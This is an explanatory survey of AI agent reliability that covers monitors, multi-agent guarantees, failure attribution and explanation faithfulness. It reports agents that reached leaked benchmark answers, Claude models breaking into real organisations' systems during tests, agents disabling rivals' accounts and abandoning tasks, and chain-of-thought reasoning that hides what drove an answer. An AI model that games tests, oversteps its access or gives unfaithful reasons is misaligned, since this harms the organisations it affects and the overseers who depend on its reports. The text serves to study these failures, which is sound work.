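*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which an agent is tested and those in which it is used. The test's failure count doesn't reveal it. A refund agent that handles 300 English claims without failure gets the same 1% limit as one that does so with 300 claims in five languages, but the first agent's limit doesn't apply to Spanish claims. To find such gaps, engineers must count the trials in each condition and look for conditions with few or none. After deployment, distribution shift typically appears as a rise in failures that doesn't coincide with an update and is concentrated in particular cases.

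The length of a task can be such a condition. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that they rarely recovered after an error. Predicting success on long tasks by multiplying the per-step success rate from short ones would be too optimistic, because it assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed.

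### When the agent behaves differently in tests

An agent may also respond to something that exists only in the test, even if it has no intention to deceive. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of the GAIA set-up that Rabanser and colleagues used. File names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and one accessible file contained the correct answers. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing their final results.

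This failure produces high test scores, but the agent does worse on similar cases in real use, and its traces may contain a correct answer without the work needed to find it. Engineers can remove the clues and repeat the test, or mix test cases into ordinary work. Running more of the same tests doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Tests can also fail to provoke the behaviour that matters, as Anthropic's did before its Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

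### Using past runs to warn of danger

Past runs can also help a monitor decide when to intervene. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses recorded traces to estimate how likely the agent is to stay safe, given its current state.

In ProbGuard's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each moment of a trace to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each combination of facts follows another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

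Suppose that, when the stove is on and the robot is away, the robot returns at the next step with probability 0.6, stays away within the time limit with probability 0.3, and exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. The probability *h* that it exceeds the limit before returning satisfies *h* = 0.1 + 0.3*h*, so *h* is about 0.14 and the chance that this absence ends safely is about 0.86. If the engineer has set a minimum of 0.9, the monitor intervenes now, although the robot hasn't broken any rule.

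A dangerous transition may be possible even if it never occurs in the recorded traces. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that the engineer considers possible, so that none of them has an estimated probability of zero.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated driving scenarios with Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged across scenarios from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so a driver would soon learn to ignore it.

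They also tested a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without the monitor, it behaved unsafely in 41% of cases and completed 59% of tasks. When the monitor warned the agent and let it reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell to 14% and task completion to 48%. The drop in unsafe behaviour is the 65% reduction that Dantas and colleagues cite in support of runtime monitoring. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell to 3%, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks.

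Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built each model from just 30 traces. They calculate that keeping the error in the estimated probability within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 traces for driving. The household tasks, under a stricter guarantee, would take at least 530. Even then, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by a poor choice of which facts the model records. If the danger depends on how full the pot is and the model records only whether the stove is on, more traces will not correct the estimate. ProbGuard also doesn't update its model while the agent runs, so engineers would need to record new traces whenever they change the agent or use it in a different setting.

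## Guarantees when several agents interact

The guarantees and estimates so far apply to one agent at a time. But agents increasingly share roads, warehouses, calendars and code, and a group can break a rule even if each member passes every check on its own.

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, use a corridor that is too narrow for both. Each enters only if the corridor was empty when it checked. A model checker can confirm that each robot obeys this rule, and either robot is safe if the other stands still. The following timing still puts both inside:

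| Step | Robot A | Robot B | Inside the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks, sees nobody | approaches | nobody |
| 2 | starts its motors | checks, sees nobody | nobody |
| 3 | enters | starts its motors | A |
| 4 | drives on | enters | A and B |

Neither robot broke its rule. The failure occurs only if B checks in the short interval between A's check and A's entry, so tests may rarely trigger it. A second check just before entering shortens the interval but doesn't remove it, because the robots can still check from opposite ends at the same time.

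Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not contact anyone outside the company, while another can send emails but not read the records. If they can message each other, they can leak the records together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this more generally with a minimal example in which two agents can reach a forbidden goal only by combining their capabilities. It concludes that validating components separately before connecting them gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. That is right if engineers do nothing more, but they can also check how the components interact.

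### Too many joint states

A model checker can verify a group of agents as one system, but the number of joint states multiplies with each agent added, because a joint state records the state of every agent. Ten agents with 20 states each have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, joint states. A checker that examined a million states per second would need about four months to check them all, and an eleventh agent would raise this to six and a half years.

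*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that shared a database while reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if each agent had only 20 states, the team would have about 10¹³⁰¹ joint states.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The main alternative is to verify each agent separately, using promises about the others. In the corridor, engineers could give A a lamp that B can see, and write down two promises:

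- A lights its lamp at least ten seconds before it enters, and keeps it lit until it has left.
- B enters only if it sees that the lamp is off, and leaves within six seconds of looking.

Suppose B is inside. It must have looked at A's lamp less than six seconds ago and seen that it was off. A was not inside then, or its lamp would have been on. A cannot have entered since, because it must light its lamp for ten seconds before entering. The two robots are therefore never inside together.

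This is assume-guarantee reasoning. Its usual notation, ⟨assumption⟩ agent ⟨guarantee⟩, makes the structure clear:

1. ⟨nothing⟩ A ⟨A keeps its lamp promise⟩
2. ⟨A keeps its lamp promise⟩ B ⟨never both inside⟩
3. Therefore ⟨nothing⟩ A and B together ⟨never both inside⟩

Engineers can check the first line without B's program and the second without A's. For ten robots with 20 states each, this could replace one search through about 10¹³ states with ten small searches, although each search must also track the promises.

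Suppose an update makes A light its lamp only three seconds before entering. B looks at time 0, sees no light, and enters at 1 second. A lights its lamp at 0.5 seconds and enters at 3.5 seconds, while B is still inside. B's program is unchanged and the proof of the second line contains no error, but its assumption is now false, so the conclusion no longer follows. The argument also fails if B's battery dies in the corridor, because A relies on B to leave on time and never checks whether the corridor is empty.

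Engineers must also avoid circular promises. If A promises to behave safely as long as B does, and B promises the same about A, they can collide without either breaking its promise. One solution is to order the agents so that each relies only on promises from earlier ones. Here A comes first because its lamp promise doesn't depend on B.

### What a group can bring about

An agent needs promises when it cannot secure an outcome alone. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express this. It extends temporal logic with statements about groups: ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ means "A and B have a joint strategy which ensures, whatever anyone else does, that …". For the corridor, one such formula is:

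⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ (¬both **U** across)

Here *both* means that both robots are inside, and *across* means that A has reached the far end. The formula means that A and B can together ensure that A gets across and that they are never both inside before it does. This is true because B can wait. The same formula with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is false because B might enter whenever A does. Alone, A can ensure only that they are never both inside, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ □¬both, by staying out forever.

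When an ATL formula holds, a strategy exists, but the agents may not follow it. For example, the robots in the table could have avoided each other but didn't. Standard ATL also assumes that every agent sees the complete state. If agents see only part of it and can remember the past, no algorithm can determine, for every ATL formula, whether it holds.

### Shields for groups

Engineers can shield a group of agents with one central shield that approves joint actions, or with a separate shield for each agent. A central shield needs constant communication, while separate shields can be far too strict.

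*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with a problem much like the corridor. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is 1 and 1. If 1 means "enter", a shield that must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does can never permit 1, so neither agent enters. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can permit 1.

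An experiment in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* shows how much time such promises can save. Cars drive in a line, and a learning agent controls each car except the front one. Each agent must keep its car less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. Cars stop if they collide.

If a car has another behind it, no shield can guarantee its safety without an assumption about the rear car, which might hit it and leave it unable to control its distance to the car ahead. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not crash into the car it protects, and the rear car's own shield ensures this. The last car needs no such assumption because no car is behind it, so the proof starts with that car and proceeds forward one car at a time.

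The researchers stopped calculating a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With a maximum gap of 50 metres instead of 200, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. Because the agents face the same task, one shield could serve all nine agents in a line of ten cars. Calculating that shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds. The researchers observed no safety violations, which is consistent with the proof.

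Some groups of agents have no such order, so Adalat and colleagues check mutual promises all at once. They start from a state in which every promise holds and confirm that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises. In one of their six test environments, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open for a third. The third agent must always have a way back until one of the agents reaches the goal. Without promises, its shield keeps it away from the doors, but it can go through if the other two promise to stay on their plates.

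Choosing the promises is difficult. *Compositional Shielding* calls it "an art" and leaves its automation to future work. Adalat and colleagues partly automate it by searching through combinations of short formulas. For a line of cars, they examined 12,001 combinations and certified 22 as safe. People still had to choose which facts the formulas could mention. The guarantee also holds only if every agent runs its certified shield, so it does not cover encounters with another company's robot that lacks one.

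### Experiments with interacting LLM agents

LLM agents rarely have verifiable guarantees, so most evidence about how they interact comes from experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing agents together even if each has already passed its own safety evaluation.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person has their own agent with a single agent that serves everyone. In one set of 25 scenarios, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as teams whose agents could message each other.

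Much of the problem was timing, as in the corridor. In 94% to 99% of the completed team runs, depending on the model, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request or already knew it. But it had seen the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of the runs. In the other runs where it had been sent the request, it ordered while the message was still unread.

The researchers then repeated failed runs with a check that blocks the order until the agent has read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73.1% of these runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when repeated without the check. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. The repeats without the check serve as a baseline, because many of the failures would have disappeared by chance.

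Delegation also failed when nobody was responsible for the overall result. In another setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of computing jobs, and the shared budget was too small to run every job. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single agent. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results of both Claude models at every team size.

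Sometimes a group of agents fails to use information that only some of its members have. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

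Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time, which can turn a small problem into a cascade. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. Each agent's repeated requests made the congestion worse for the others. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

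Conflicting instructions caused the most alarming behaviour. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Each instruction would have been harmless alone. In 120 runs per model, agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' software. Mythos 5 agents agreed a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. Even a truce may not give users what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their assigned task.

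A group can also fail because each agent waits for the others. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents chose simultaneously, this deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for a program that acted at random. The test is strict, since it counts a run as deadlocked even if a philosopher could still put a fork down. The models are about a year old, and each figure is based on only 20 or 30 runs.

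One round of messages barely helped Gemini, but three rounds reduced deadlock to zero. Instructing even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left also reduced it to zero. Assume-guarantee reasoning relies on this kind of promise. If every agent keeps it, they cannot all end up holding one fork and waiting for another. But a language model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, so a guarantee would also need a monitor that enforces the order.

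### Attributing a failure to an agent

Interaction also makes outcomes harder to explain. In the corridor collision, A and B each entered because the corridor was empty when they checked, and their logs record this accurately. Neither log alone explains the collision, which depends on the order of events across both. Similarly, the agent that placed the food order can truthfully report that it had seen no special request, even though the other agent truthfully reports sending one.

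Researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent responsible for a failure. They often look for what *DCFA* (2026) calls the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the standard test collection, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems that used GPT-4o. Each run has a label marking the step where the decisive error occurred.

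The simplest method is to give a language model the complete log and ask which agent made the decisive error, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who introduced the collection in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tested this method and two others that examine the log in parts. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

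*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how errors spread through a run. It identifies the step that caused a failure more accurately than the methods it was compared with, but every method in the comparison identified the responsible agent much more reliably than the step.

It may also be wrong to look for a single decisive error. In the corridor, there would have been no collision if A had waited at step 3 or if B had waited at step 4. Choosing the earliest error puts the blame on A, although A entered an empty corridor and B drove in after it. A different criterion, suggested by ATL, is whether an agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Both robots had one, since either could have stayed out. An engineer would probably blame the rule they shared, but that answer would be wrong under a test that accepts only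 one agent and one step per failure.

Better records can make attribution easier. Paliskara and colleagues traced many failed orders to unread messages by comparing what each agent had sent with what the ordering agent had received when it acted. They could not have done this with only a log of each agent's own actions and reasons.

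## Producing an explanation of an agent's decision

The logs that help engineers attribute a failure can also be used to explain an ordinary decision. But few people could find the reason for one action in the complete record of a run, so a person or a program has to select the parts that are relevant to whoever is asking.

The operator of a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store needs a short answer. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that in an emergency, a detailed answer could use up the time needed to avert the danger. An investigator who arrives after an accident needs the whole record, including details that nobody thought important at the time. The user of the online shop's refund agent may be a clerk who wants to know whether to accept a proposed decision. The person affected is the customer. If the agent rejects a claim, the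 customer needs a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "the return period ended on 3 May".

Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that the experts who best understand a system, such as its engineers, are the wrong people to judge whether its explanations are useful to a layperson.

### What people want to know

Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. One finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why an event happened want to know why it happened instead of another event, which Miller calls the foil. Explanations are also selective, since people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually settle for one or two causes. Causes satisfy people better than statistics do. For example, a customer whose claim was rejected would learn little from hearing that the shop rejects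 90% of similar claims.

People often leave the foil unstated. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

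Krarup and colleagues also showed 15 people videos of three plans, collected 168 questions about them, and classified 90% as contrastive. This supports Miller less strongly than it seems. In the largest group, of 75 questions, people asked why a plan included an action rather than leaving it out, and almost any question about an action fits that form.

### "Why not the shorter route?"

Suppose the inspection robot can reach its next checkpoint by two routes. Its rule is to take the fastest route with a radiation dose of at most 5 units.

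| | Longer route | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Dose | 3 | 8 |
| Within the limit of 5 | yes | no |

The robot takes the longer route, and the operator asks, "Why not the shorter one?" A good contrastive answer is "The shorter route has a dose of 8, and the limit is 5." This answer omits the destination, the battery level and much else that influenced the robot's behaviour, because these are the same for both routes.

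The operator may also want to know what would reverse the choice. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would do so. The robot would take the shorter route if its dose fell from 8 to 5, or if somebody raised the limit from 5 to 8. Changing the travel times would not be enough, since the robot would choose the longer route even if it took an hour. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes.

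A different robot could make the same choice for another reason. Suppose it has no limit, adds the minutes to the dose, and takes the route with the lower total. The longer route scores 12 + 3 = 15 and the shorter one 9 + 8 = 17, so this robot also takes the longer route. But its choice would reverse if the shorter route's dose fell below 6, or if the longer route took more than 14 minutes. Somebody who sees only the choice cannot tell which robot made it. To explain the choice correctly, the software needs access to the rule that the robot applied.

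### Tracing a BDI agent's action to its reasons

A BDI agent stores its rules explicitly, so software can trace an action back to the plan that contained it, the goal that the plan served, and the beliefs that made the plan applicable. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) adds the agent's reasons for not choosing the alternatives.

The agent in Winikoff's example wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, or decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

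- **Goal:** to get kitchen coffee.
- **Beliefs:** it has its own card, a staff card is available, and Ann is not in her office.
- **Preferences:** it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, and its own card to a colleague's.

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the software drops every reason for choosing the kitchen, because both cards would lead to kitchen coffee. The remaining explanation is that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

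To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans. When the full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation was about the same length no matter how long the full one was. But the method requires programmers to record the conditions for each option, and the agent to log which conditions held.

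A contrastive explanation can also fail by assuming the wrong foil. In one scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation took the alternative to be tossing the pancake in the air, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation in that case, and Winikoff suspects this was because they didn't expect that foil. Asking the person to name the alternative avoids this problem.

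A robot can also offer explanations without being asked. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that behaved unexpectedly, for example by opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a person wanted an explanation. On average, people rated the usefulness of explanations that stated the key circumstances, such as that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding cups, at 4.4 out of 5. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9, and a statement of its overall goal scored 1.6.

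Their software keeps a list of the actions that a user expects to follow each action. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and the software adds it to the list. This takes little computation, but a robot that starts with an empty list explains every action at first. The robot also never explains the same sequence twice, even if the user has forgotten the reason or the circumstances have changed.

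### An architecture for hazardous sites

A robot can explain a decision only if it kept the relevant information. The architecture for hazardous sites therefore sends all information from the robot's sensors and other parts to a central component, which contains a BDI agent and an "Explainer". Parts may send information directly to each other to avoid delays, as long as the central component receives a copy.

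The main example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. If the operator asks why the rover abandoned its route to Waypoint B and went to Waypoint C, the Explainer can find the sensor reading, the belief that there was an obstacle, and the rule against collisions. It can also show an image of the supposed obstacle, so the operator can judge whether the belief was correct. The image is useful because the architecture allows neural networks to interpret camera images, and tracing a decision back to the belief "there is an obstacle" does not explain why the network detected one.

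The Explainer can also answer questions about actions that the rover has not attempted. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X, the agent evaluates the instruction without carrying it out, and might find that X is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. Inspectors could use these questions to check the safety rules before the rover enters the building, although a few correct refusals would be much weaker evidence than model checking.

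In their October 2022 paper, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell only propose this design and leave its implementation to future work. The rover is a worked example rather than an experiment. Ordinary BDI agents would also need modification before they could evaluate an instruction without acting on it.

### Building the alternative plan

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and its output need not include a reason for each step. Krarup and colleagues answer questions about such plans by constructing the alternative. If a user asks why truck 1 rather than truck 2 carries a crate, their software adds the constraint that truck 2 must carry it, and the planner solves the problem again. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a comparison of the two plans that lists the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost. A delivery that takes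 20 minutes longer with truck 2 would explain the planner's choice, although the user may instead find that truck 2 is faster and gives a better plan.

The main drawback is the extra planning. Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions about truck deliveries, lifts and the schedules of a space-station crew. The median delay beyond the original planning time was under 4 seconds for every problem, but the longest delay was 117 seconds. For two of the crew problems, the planner found no plan in the time allowed when a question required it to leave out an action. A user cannot tell from that result alone whether the alternative is impossible or just hard to find. The planner may also find an unnecessarily slow version of the user's alternative, which makes the original plan look better than it is.

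This method would give an unhelpful answer for the inspection robot. If the dose limit is a fixed constraint and the software forces the robot onto the shorter route, no valid plan exists, and the planner may not report which constraint caused the failure.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent break its rules, with a penalty for each one broken. The agent looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. To answer a question, the software rules out the agent's choice, solves the problem again and reports which rules the new solution breaks. If it ruled out the robot's longer route, it could report that the shorter one breaks the dose limit.

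Merhout and Inclezan built the framework for an agent that schedules hospital nurses under twenty rules, and also tried it on a planning problem. In one example, a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off. The software generates a new schedule without that day off and detects that it breaks the rule giving Zelda her first weekly day off on a Saturday.

An explanation can be wrong when the solver does not finish its search. In one example, a user asks why Howard does not have the day shift on 8 February. The software gives Howard that shift and runs the solver, but stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule found, in which a nurse called Yanni loses her preferred shift. The software then reports that all possible schedules would break a rule, with a note that other schedules may break different rules. But the solver stopped before checking them all, so there might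 be one that breaks none.

When Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people, nine found each one clear on first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard's case. The survey measured whether people understood the explanations, so it would not have revealed the false claim of completeness.

### Correcting a mistaken picture

An accurate explanation can still fail to address the cause of a person's confusion. Suppose the inspection robot's operator knows that the dose limit is 5 but believes that the shorter route has a dose of only 2. The useful answer is that the route's dose is 8. If the operator knows the dose but thinks that the limit is 10, the useful answer is that the limit is 5.

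Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turn this idea into a method that compares the agent's model of the task with the person's and looks for the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the agent's plan the best one available. Their example is a Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, and does both with a single tucking action. A person who doesn't know about these requirements expects the robot to pick up a block and drive away, and wonders why it tucks in its arm before driving. The smallest sufficient correction is that moving requires a tucked arm.

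That correction omits the need to lower the body. If the person later learns that the robot's body must also be low before it moves, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Listing every difference between the two models would also work, but the list could be very long.

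Finding the smallest correction can require a lot of computation, because the software may have to test many combinations of changes and solve a planning problem for each. There may also be more than one smallest correction. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

The most serious difficulty is finding out what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has the person's model, in the same formal language as the robot's, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. For most operators, neither assumption holds, although software could ask them a few questions about the facts most likely to matter. The method also assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the robot's radiation map is out of date and the operator's information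 is right, the explanation will present a true belief as a mistake.

### Explaining learned behaviour

All these methods need explicit rules or a model of the task. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) may have neither. Typically, its neural network scores each possible action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

Engineers can explain how such an agent generally behaves by showing people what it did in a selection of situations. They might choose common situations, or those where the scores differ most, because a wrong choice there would have the worst consequences. A short selection is easy to follow, but it can leave out the rare situations in which the agent fails.

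To explain a single choice, engineers can change one input at a time and see when the choice changes. Suppose a learned version of the inspection robot avoids the shorter route at doses of 8 and 7 but takes it at 6. The dose affects the choice, but the robot has not learned the limit of 5. An operator told only that the robot "considers radiation" would not discover this.

Each such test is quick, but the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If engineers change only one input at a time, they can miss effects that depend on two inputs together. They may also create situations that could never occur, where the network's choice is poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

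### The records an LLM agent leaves

An LLM agent also depends on a neural network, but it leaves much more text behind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that an investigator might need. The table shows the main ones for a refund agent that has rejected a claim for a broken vase.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
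| Instructions and messages | the shop's refund rules, the customer's complaint | what the agent had to do |
| Information from tools | the order date from the database | what information the agent had |
| Actions, with times | the command that closed the claim | what the agent did, and in what order |
| Chain of thought | "The return period ended yesterday" | what reason the model wrote before acting |
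| Versions and settings | the model version and random seed | how to reproduce the run |

The action log is the firmest basis for an explanation, but it mainly establishes what happened. If the agent looked up the order date and then closed the claim, the date may not have been the reason. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a decision from information that supports it. For example, a false note in the agent's memory could lead it to reject the claim, but the note would not justify the rejection.

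An agent's chain of thought often supplies the missing reason in readable form and can immediately reveal a misunderstanding. But *From Features to Actions* (2026) warns that this reasoning can be persuasive and misleading, so researchers have to test separately whether the stated reason produced the decision.

People can also question the agent afterwards, which is easy and allows follow-up questions, such as why the agent didn't ask for a photograph. However, the model writes its answer after the decision, and may have no record of that decision without the log. If it is given the log, it can interpret what happened much as another reader would, and may produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

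The length of traces is another problem. For *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) collected 548 traces from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. With its instructions, a trace could exceed 250,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. A small language model given each trace directly produced no explanation for 99 of them, even after 20 attempts. This was partly because the free service they used limited input length, so models that accept longer inputs should fail less often.

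Their alternative first divides the user's request into requirements. For a refund, one requirement might be to confirm that the customer bought the item within the last 30 days. At each step, the software records whether the agent acts as if it has met the requirement, and whether the trace contains evidence for it. If the agent issues the refund without evidence of the purchase date, the software marks the requirement as "ungrounded" in a report. If the database has returned the date but the agent keeps looking for it, the software marks the evidence as missed. A language model then writes a summary from this report instead of the raw trace.

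The method produced a summary for every trace. In a small human evaluation, raters judged 46% of the summaries written directly from traces to be inaccurate, but none of the 32 written from the structured reports. The reports contained errors because a language model extracts the evidence. About 82% of their entries were correct under a strict comparison with reports that people wrote. The method also takes more processing than a single request to a model, and it has been tried only on question-answering tasks.

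An explanation based on an agent's log can cover only what the log contains. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent that logs only screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

Keeping complete logs also conflicts with privacy, since they may contain customers' messages and personal details. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. If a shop relied on such a service and kept no log of its own, it might be impossible to reconstruct a decision that a customer complained about six weeks later. A log is also weak evidence if somebody could have altered it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few reported any way to detect tampering.

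## Testing whether the stated reasons caused the decision

The refund agent wrote that it rejected the claim for a broken vase because the return period had ended. The period may have ended even if the agent rejected the claim for another reason. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. Careful reading may not expose an unfaithful explanation, because the facts it cites can all be true.

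### Changing the reason and rerunning the agent

The basic test is to change the stated reason, leave everything else alone, run the agent again, and see whether the decision changes. For the vase, an engineer could copy the claim to a test database and move the order date a week later, so that the return period is still open. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the engineer needs many runs of each version. The table gives made-up results for two agents that both gave the date as their reason.

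| Version of the claim | First agent rejects | Second agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Order date a week later | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Original date, with a photograph of the damage | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The first agent's explanation is faithful, because the agent accepts the claim once the date is no longer a problem. The second agent cited a true fact that had almost no effect on its decision, so a customer who proved the date was wrong would still get no refund.

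An engineer can easily test a stated reason because the explanation identifies what to change, but an omitted reason, such as the missing photograph, is harder to find because the engineer has to think of it first.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with their own statements, defines faithfulness in terms of the test. The tester changes the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and gives the model the altered prompt. The chain of thought is faithful if the model's behaviour on both prompts matches what its reasoning implies.

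A stated reason can be true and still fail the test. If the vase was also a clearance item, which the shop never refunds, the agent would reject the claim even with a later date, although the original date alone would have been enough to reject it. The engineer would have to remove the clearance rule before testing the date. Reruns measure how an agent tends to behave in a situation, so they are only indirect evidence about the one run that a customer complains about.

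### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers began to test chains of thought systematically in 2023. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Lanham and colleagues found that models differed widely in how much their answers depended on their written reasoning, and that larger models' reasoning seemed less faithful. Later work suggested that size matters less than training and problem difficulty. Models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem needs a lot of computation.

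In other experiments, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a note that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint, and models usually disclosed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. Training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

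Those models are now obsolete, but the design has a limitation that also applies to newer ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a planted hint tests only one known cue and one behaviour chosen in advance. It cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions and found unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Something other than the comparison must have affected at least one answer.

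### Anthropic's changing account of four incidents

In 2026 Anthropic urgently needed to know whether a model's stated reasons were its real ones, after four of its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it did have access, and in seven runs the models attacked systems outside the exercise.

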